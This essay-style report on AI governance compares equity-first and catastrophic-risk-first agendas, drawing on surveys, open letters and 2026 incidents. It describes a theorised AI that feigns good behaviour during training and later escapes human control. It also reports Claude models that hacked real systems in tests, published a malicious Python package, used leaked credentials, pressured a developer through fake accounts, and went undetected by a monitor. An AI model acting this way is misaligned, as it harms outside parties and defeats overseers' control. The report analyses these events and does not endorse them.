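# Fair distribution and catastrophic risk in AI governance: where the two goals conflict and where they agree

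## Two agendas for governing AI, and the terms they share

In September 2026, leaders from Norway, Finland and 18 other countries, with the President of the European Commission, called for stronger oversight of the most capable AI models "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The Finnish president's office published their statement as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement combined two aims that people in AI governance often pursue separately. AI governance means the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that determine who may build and use AI, and on what terms. The equity agenda consists of proposals whose main aim is to distribute AI's benefits, harms, resources and decision-making power more fairly, within and between countries. The catastrophic-risk agenda consists of proposals whose main aim is to make very large-scale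 disasters caused by AI, including human extinction, less likely. The two agendas can support each other, but they can also conflict, because a rule that restricts dangerous models to a small group may restrict useful ones to that group too.

### What a fair distribution would distribute

In philosophy, distributive justice is the question of how to allocate benefits, burdens and opportunities among people. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) sorts the main Western theories by what goods they would distribute, to whom, and on what basis. Answering the same three questions specifies what someone means by equity in AI.

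The goods include computing power, the models themselves, the income that AI brings to owners and workers, and a say in decisions. Fair distribution also concerns exposure to harms, which according to an essay in Scientific American include wrongful arrests, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. A country can gain one of these goods without another. If all its citizens get a free foreign chatbot, for example, they have access to a model but no say over what it refuses to discuss.

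Philosophers disagree about whether a say in decisions can be distributed like other goods. According to *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026), some liberal theorists treat power, status and respect as things to divide into shares, while Iris Marion Young objected in 1990 that respect and esteem are relations between people and cannot be divided. If Young is right, extra computing power would not make up for being excluded from writing the rules. John Rawls's theory points to the same conclusion, because it treats everyone's equal claim to basic liberties, including political participation, as more basic than his better-known principle that inequality is just only when it benefits the worst-off.

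The recipients may be people within one country, whole countries, or generations, and whether a distribution looks fair depends on which are compared. A national data centre in Kenya might narrow the gap between Kenya and the United States but widen the one between Nairobi and the countryside. Future generations are a difficult case because they would suffer the effects of a catastrophe without having had any vote on the risk.

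Then comes the standard. Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes. Programme A brings a rich region 10 units of benefit and a poor region 2; programme B brings them 6 and 3. Someone who counts only the total picks A, by 12 to 9. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes three rival standards:

- Maximin picks whichever option leaves the worst-off group best placed, which is B, since 3 is more than 2.
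- Prioritarianism adds up the benefits but gives extra weight to the worst-off. With a weight of *w* on the poor region, B wins when 6 + 3*w* exceeds 10 + 2*w*, so only when *w* is above 4.
- Sufficientarianism asks whether everyone reaches a minimum. If the minimum is 3, only B will do; if it is 2, both pass.

So two people who both want fairness, and who agree on every number, can still disagree about what to fund.

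### How AI could cause a catastrophe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. They concede that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The financial one is low, since a single very bad hurricane can cost that much. Much confusion comes from people taking "catastrophic" to mean "existential", but existential risk is a far narrower idea, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

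Most scenarios follow one of three routes. Misuse means someone deliberately causes harm with AI, for instance by designing a pathogen for release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report also describes a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that human control fades even though no system resists it.

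Seizure of power is the route that leaves humans in charge, but either the wrong people or too few of them. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could seize power without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists who might take over an automated military: a foreign enemy through a cyberattack, people at the companies that build it, or leaders already in office.

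The same work describes a slower path that needs no coup. If two economies double every ten years and one is ten years ahead, the leader stays twice as large. If growth speeds up until both double every five years, the same lead makes it four times as large, even though both follow the same growth curve. Whether AI will speed up growth that much is uncertain, but this possibility is why a modest lead worries people.

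Concentration of power, in which a few firms, states or people gain economic, political or military control over AI, therefore belongs to both agendas. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks. They also gave "inequality and unemployment" a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations. These results are averages of expert belief, and the low financial threshold for catastrophe probably makes it easier for inequality to qualify. Still, the experts clearly did not treat distribution and catastrophe as separate subjects.

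### Compute, thresholds and access to models

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power they use to train and run models, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. A large AI data centre links many thousands of chips similar to the one in a gaming PC. Public compute is computing power that governments or public bodies pay for and allocate to researchers, small firms or public services.

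A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If eight billion people each did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

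A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Similarly, a driver needs a lorry licence above a certain vehicle weight, whatever the lorry carries. Vehicle weight and training compute are both crude proxies for danger, but they are easy to measure in advance. Training compute may be becoming a cruder proxy. Bengio and colleagues report large gains from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer, and a count of training FLOP doesn't include that computing power.

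A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Models lose this status as more capable ones appear, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far behind the frontier.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without asking permission, whether or not its data and code are also public, and the developer cannot recall the copies. These features spread access, but they also make open models hard to police. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks spread irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. With gated access, the provider decides whom to serve, can watch for misuse, and can cut a user off.

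The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. For example, another lock-picking manual adds little risk in a town whose library already has five. Benefit sharing means transferring money, compute, model access or skills from those who lead in AI to those who do not.

### Two communities and the letters of 2023

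The fairness community grew out of data mining, where researchers began to worry about biased systems in the 2000s. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces it from there to the conference now called FAccT, by way of civil-society investigations and a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) calls that conference the field's central venue. FAccT and AIES, its sister conference on AI, ethics and society, both first published proceedings in 2018.

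Much of the early work concerned definitions of fairness. For example, one definition requires a lender to treat similar applicants alike, while another requires error rates to match across groups. Some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, so choosing among them is a moral decision as well as a technical one.

The existential-risk literature has a separate origin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed after 19 years, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the worry that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought a similar worry to a wider public. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) defines the resulting field, AI existential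 safety, as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction.

AI safety researchers often published in preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. The two fields also differed in their values. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the safety side as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, and the ethics side as prioritarian or egalitarian.

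The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The first work it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper from the fairness conference about the harms of large language models, but the paper's authors promptly rejected the letter.

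Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarking synthetic media, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. According to the summary accompanying DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms are already present and result from what people and companies do with automated systems, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

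Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. The executive committee of FAccT, with more than 250 members of its community, answered that research had already produced tools for a safer future and that policymakers should use them.

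Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, looked for equal hostility on both sides but concluded that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström sympathizes with AI safety, but the conclusion fits the events of 2023, when fairness researchers replied to the letters safety groups had written.

### From camps to proposals

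"AI ethics" and "AI safety" are names for networks of people and are poor guides to what a given person wants. Bristow and colleagues point out that a wrongful arrest is a safety matter to the person arrested, and that concern for distant generations is itself an ethical position.

Many people hold both goals. In 2023 the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, whose members come from different sectors and disciplines, agreed that present harms and neglected future risks both need urgent attention. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, linked AI safety in the Global South to fair access to compute. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories range from Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon, calls for broadly shared prosperity, no AI monopolies, and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree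 that it is safe and the public supports it. Admittedly, it is easy to sign a list of more than thirty principles, and doing so doesn't show which goal a signer would give up if the two conflicted.

It is more informative to ask how each proposal would affect the chance of catastrophe, and how it would affect the distribution of access, income, harm and influence over decisions, compared with what would happen without it. The answers can differ for two demands in the same document.

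The pause letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the signatories were right about the race between labs, this would have allowed some time for safety work, though nobody could say how much risk that would have removed. As for distribution, OpenAI's rivals could have caught up with GPT-4 while nobody moved past it, but people already harmed by biased systems would have gained nothing. The letter also asks for legal liability for AI-caused harm, which would compensate the people harmed and give developers a reason to prevent accidents, at least up to the point where the damages would bankrupt them.

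## The case for putting fair distribution first

Three groups argue that AI governance should start with who gains, who is harmed and who decides. Critics of corporate power want to reduce a few American companies' control over the technology. Governments of poorer countries, and many UN officials, want a share of it and a say in its rules. Unions and civil rights groups want to protect the people whom AI systems rank, watch and replace. The groups often work together, but the first two have one major disagreement, over data centres. The critics of corporate power tend to want fewer of them, while the governments tend to want more in their own countries.

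### The argument they share

The common argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI already causes harms that people can measure.
2. These harms fall mostly on those with the least power to refuse or contest them.
3. Whoever controls AI now will shape every later choice about it.
4. So governments should deal with the distribution of benefits, harms and control first.

Automated systems do measurable harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share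 of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Some harm happens before a product exists. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 studies of language models, cites clinical work that found symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among people who label violent or hateful text to train models to refuse it.

The patients in Obermeyer's study could not have found the error themselves, because finding it took researchers with access to the program's scores and the medical records. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, generalises from similar cases in banking, hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement. It argues that the powerful mostly use AI on people who can't opt out, often can't see the system, and have no remedy when it makes a mistake. The claim rests on many cases rather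 than a measured rate, and it fits government and workplace systems better than chatbots that people choose to download.

The evidence on jobs is more mixed. *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that employment of younger workers in AI-exposed fields is already falling. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

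The best figures on differences in use between countries come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. Half a year earlier the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. But adoption grew by about 8% in relative terms in both groups, so the change can be described either as a widening divide or as growth at the same pace. Microsoft derives these figures from use of its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably less reliable where people mostly go online by phone.

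Figures on income are forecasts. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2025) estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Poor countries would still gain in this forecast, so someone who compares countries will object to the gap more than someone who asks only whether everyone reaches a decent minimum.

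All of this makes distribution important, but the case for putting it first depends on the claim about control. For companies, Brennan and colleagues point to the antitrust case against Google, where it emerged that AI start-ups cannot grow or reach customers without the infrastructure of the big technology firms. OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser. For countries, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, described the fear that AI is developing so fast that those left behind may never catch up. His interview with UN News appears in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

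If that is right, waiting is harmful because each year of delay makes the existing owners harder to dislodge. But a catastrophe would also shape every later choice, far more thoroughly than a monopoly would. So the premise about control justifies putting distribution ahead of preventing catastrophe only if control also affects how likely a catastrophe is. Some people who hold this view claim that it does, which makes their case much stronger.

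### The critique of corporate power

Brennan and colleagues ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. They trace that power to around 2012, when researchers found that existing methods improved greatly with more data and computing power. The largest technology firms already had both. They hired the talent, came to dominate the main research conferences, and steered the field towards ever larger models, which only they and their partners could afford. On this account, the idea that bigger models are better is partly a business strategy, though it is taken for a scientific finding.

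Their programme has five parts:

- Show working people how the AI industry acts against their economic interests, for instance through software that sets individual prices and wages.
- Back worker organising, and aim it at the direction of the whole technology as well as its use in the workplace.
- Adopt a "zero trust" policy, meaning firm bans on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage from development to use, and no self-assessment by companies.
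- Connect campaigns that now run separately, such as those on data privacy, market power and national security.
- Pay for public innovation that does not have AI at its centre.

By 2026 much of this dispute was about building data centres. In April the AI Now Institute published a toolkit of state and local policies to stop the expansion of AI data centres. In November its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) urged Congress to reject a bill that would speed up their construction, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the industry. The statement objects that the bill would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies, and would give electricity customers only token protection in return.

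The institute also says that voters rejected the AI buildout in that month's midterm elections, which gave Democrats both houses of Congress. This claim has some support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily with them. But voters had other reasons to change the majority, and people can oppose a data centre next door and still use AI every day.

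*Artificial Power* said in June 2025 that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon, and often failed at basic tasks. That part is now out of date, because models have become far more capable. But the paper also said that its argument holds "whether or not the technology even works well". This was a wise caveat, because a company that controls a very capable product has real power over everyone else, whereas a useless product mainly puts the company's investors at risk.

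Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres examine why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Their 2024 paper traces the goal to seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism, the oldest, is the hope of enhancing human beings with technology, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh most in decisions now. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that this outlook grew out of Anglo-American eugenics and kept many of its prejudices. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers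 use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

The history may explain why some founders and funders find AGI attractive, but whether the danger of losing control of such a system is real doesn't depend on who worried about it first. The people who worry about it also don't all belong to one circle. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

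Gebru and Torres also make a stronger argument, based on engineering. They write in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a bridge against a stated load, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can say when the testing is finished. They therefore recommend building tools with a defined purpose, according to Jaiswal's summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Developers can reply that they test general models for particular dangers, such as help with making pathogens, but those tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers don't agree on what AGI is. Many people who fear extinction could accept this argument and its conclusion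 that companies should not build such a system.

### Development and sovereignty

For many governments, the main danger is exclusion. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI made this case in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which examined membership in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. The body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue open to every state, both of which now exist. It also recommended a network for training officials and researchers, and a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills.

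The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) also asks member states to build the skills, data and infrastructure to develop AI for African needs while keeping its risks low. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including many members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris, treats narrowing digital divides as a priority and says countries must own their transition strategies.

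"Sovereignty" here means that a state can decide how AI works within its borders without depending on a foreign company or government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls it a central organising principle of recent national policy, and finds that more than half of newly adopted national AI strategies came from developing countries that previously had none. Writing a strategy costs little compared with building a power station, so these strategies are better evidence of what governments want than of what they can do.

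The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the UN's new scientific panel proposed a shared framework for responsible development because AI adoption was growing unevenly across the world. Egriselda López of El Salvador, the dialogue's other co-chair, told UN News that some countries have strong infrastructure and research while others still struggle to get people online.

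A government that wins control of its own AI may use it to watch its own citizens, and critics of corporate power would quickly notice this weakness in the case. Tammsaar also said that AI in the wrong hands could be used to coerce people and undermine democratic structures.

### Labour and civil rights

In July 2025, days before the Trump administration published its plan for American dominance in AI, more than 90 organisations, including unions, consumer groups and environmental groups, launched a rival People's AI Action Plan. Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* lists the rival plan's aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* later put the number of member groups at more than 130.

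The plan contains few concrete proposals because the coalition left those to its members, who work on issues as different as immigration and children's online safety. Its most specific demand is that teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and the communities most affected decide how institutions use AI, and be free to refuse some uses altogether. The coalition objects to some uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. Cathy Kennedy, the president of National Nurses United, said that nurses support AI that helps them care for patients and oppose its use to cut labour costs at patients' expense.

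Amba Kak, who helps lead both AI Now and the coalition, predicted that the government would answer every question about jobs, air, water or children with "But what about China?", according to AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*.

In Congress, these groups have spent much of their effort defending state laws. A 2025 proposal would have shielded the industry from state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The dispute returned in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter published by Demand Progress, concedes that the draft has worthwhile parts, including workforce training and transparency from the largest developers, but says Congress could pass these without overriding the states. The signatories include the AI Now Institute and AFSCME,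 a large union of public employees, according to a copy of the letter published by Check My Ads.

A separate letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, asks that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling". For example, if Congress required employers to tell applicants when software screens them, a floor would let a state also require a test for racial bias, while a ceiling would not. The signatories include the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as well as Encode AI, which co-sponsored a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. The alliance makes sense because states need the same power to legislate whether they are regulating hiring software or the testing of frontier models.

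### What they say about catastrophe

The most dismissive answers come from people who doubt the forecasts. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a conference on AGI risk to a service in somebody else's church. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more carefully that unknowns multiply the further ahead one looks, so plans for distant dangers are impractical. That argument was more persuasive when very capable AI seemed decades away. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and would handle the real ones with established risk assessment methods. Brennan and colleagues also describe a large-scale danger that does not require superintelligence. If banks, hospitals and schools all rely on the same cloud provider, one failure can stop them all at once.

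UN officials rarely dismiss catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told UN News that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and complained in the same interview that the world has no good way to share the benefits. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a statement by former heads of government and AI researchers, warns of biological, chemical and nuclear risks and calls for "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects as well. The text that launched the People's AI Action Plan mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. For a nurses' union, that omission probably reflects leaving those risks to other groups more than dismissing them.

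AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, responds to the hardest objection, which is that even a grave injustice to thousands of people looks small beside a disaster that could kill billions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that this comparison is biased, because even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any present harm once it is multiplied by a nearly infinite number of future people. They add that the 1% comes from polls of experts, not from observed frequencies like those of coin tosses. They also deny that benefits elsewhere can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

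These replies only partly succeed. The objection holds even if we count only people now alive, since a 1% chance of killing all eight billion amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A danger with no measured frequency can still be large, and governments prepare for many events that have never happened. The point about rights is a strong argument against jailing people without trial to prevent a disaster, but it is less helpful to an official deciding which inspectors to hire first, because neither choice violates anyone's rights.

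Their best answer is that injustice can lead to catastrophe. Human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that can't coordinate can't deal with existential threats. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. They admit that it needs empirical research, and their comparison is the kind of unmeasured estimate they criticise in others. Still, the mechanism is credible, because a government that has silenced its press and courts is less likely to find out that a laboratory has hidden a failed safety test.

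If they are right, protecting rights is also a way of preventing disasters, and the objection loses much of its force. But within the equity agenda, the argument gives a strong reason to protect courts, elections, journalists and whistleblowers, and a much weaker one to subsidise chatbots or build a data centre in every country.

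## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first can accept almost everything that critics say about today's AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) conceded that AI systems may discriminate against people who are already marginalised, and that researchers are far from solving the problem. Supporters of this priority disagree with the critics about what to do first. They argue that highly capable AI may come soon and could cause an irreversible disaster, and that companies and governments do too little to prevent one because much of the benefit would go to other people. Such a disaster would also destroy every gain in fairness, so they conclude that prevention should come first.

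### A disaster that nobody can undo

The claim that highly capable AI may come soon has become easier to defend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), those models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

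After most harms, a society can still learn from what went wrong. Once Obermeyer and colleagues found the error in the program that picked patients for extra care, its users could correct it. The correction couldn't undo the harm to earlier patients, including any deaths, but later patients could get better care. If a disaster kills everyone or puts AI permanently outside human control, nobody will be able to correct the mistake, so the safeguards have to work the first time.

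People who put distribution first make a similar claim about ownership: today's owners may become impossible to dislodge. But monopolies have fallen before, as Standard Oil did when the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911 after decades of dominance. Ownership becomes irreversible only if the owners gain enough power to block every later correction, and people who worry about catastrophe already count that as a seizure of power.

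Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe one way an AI system could come to take control from people. Developers train a system by rewarding the outputs they want, but the reward captures their intentions imperfectly. One system learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage, and when researchers moved the coin, it still ran to the right. Developers could switch these systems off. A much more capable system with the wrong goal might work out that its developers would switch it off too, behave well during training, and act only when people could no longer stop it. Researchers have often seen systems learn the wrong goal, but the rest of this account is mostly theory.

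### The cost-benefit case

Competition makes the danger worse. Suppose five labs each estimate the danger of releasing a new model. Even if their estimates are right on average, the lab with the lowest estimate is likely to release first, so the most optimistic lab decides for everyone. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse.

Governments underinvest in preventing global catastrophes because prevention saves people everywhere, but each government usually counts only its own citizens when it sets the budget. Shulman and Thornley imagine a programme that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over ten years by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

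They also argue that the US government should spend much more on its own, even if it counts only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and calculate as follows:

1. A package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. The package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
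3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Those years alone are worth about $517 billion, so the case doesn't depend on counting benefits to people not yet born.

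The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is 0.5 percentage points.

AI safety research and governance are also a small part of the package, at up to $10 billion, and most of the rest would go on pandemics. On the same assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction to require of research funding, but the calculation doesn't justify a pause or a cap on training, because it leaves out their main drawback, which is the delay to medicines and economic growth. Cost-benefit analysis also doesn't require officials to put prevention first. An official who follows it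 would fund every programme whose benefits exceed its costs, including some fairness programmes.

Nick Bostrom's 2013 argument depends on the far future. Shulman and Thornley attribute to Bostrom and several other philosophers the view that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would deprive an enormous number of future people of happy lives. They object that many people reject this premise and that it would justify excessive sacrifices. A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, even if the colonies lowered the risk only slightly. Voters wouldn't tolerate that for long. Officials can reject Bostrom's argument and still conclude that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

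### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and later found a fourth case. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional machine and find hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

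Claude Mythos 5 caused the most worrying incident. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider and published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

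Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the same model misbehaved in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training had improved them or they had realised they were being tested.

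In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called a similar incident involving an OpenAI agent more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's first disclosure. Anthropic initially took a similar view of its own incidents, but concluded in September that its models had also been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing. Both explanations can be right, because proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins and a well-behaved model would have stopped even without it.

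The incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably predict what their models will do. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led that system to the conclusion that nothing was real. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a model would hide its goals and seize control. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards used in its released products.

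METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report probably gives this view better support. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July. But they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and found the report much too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. The reassurance from limited capabilities will not last as models improve. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

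The review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It also judged catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

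The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control at that time. It also found that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These findings support some premises of the case for putting catastrophic risk first, but the report makes no policy recommendations and so doesn't endorse the conclusion.

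### From safety tests to a cap on training

The mildest proposals require developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions are turning some of these practices into law. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

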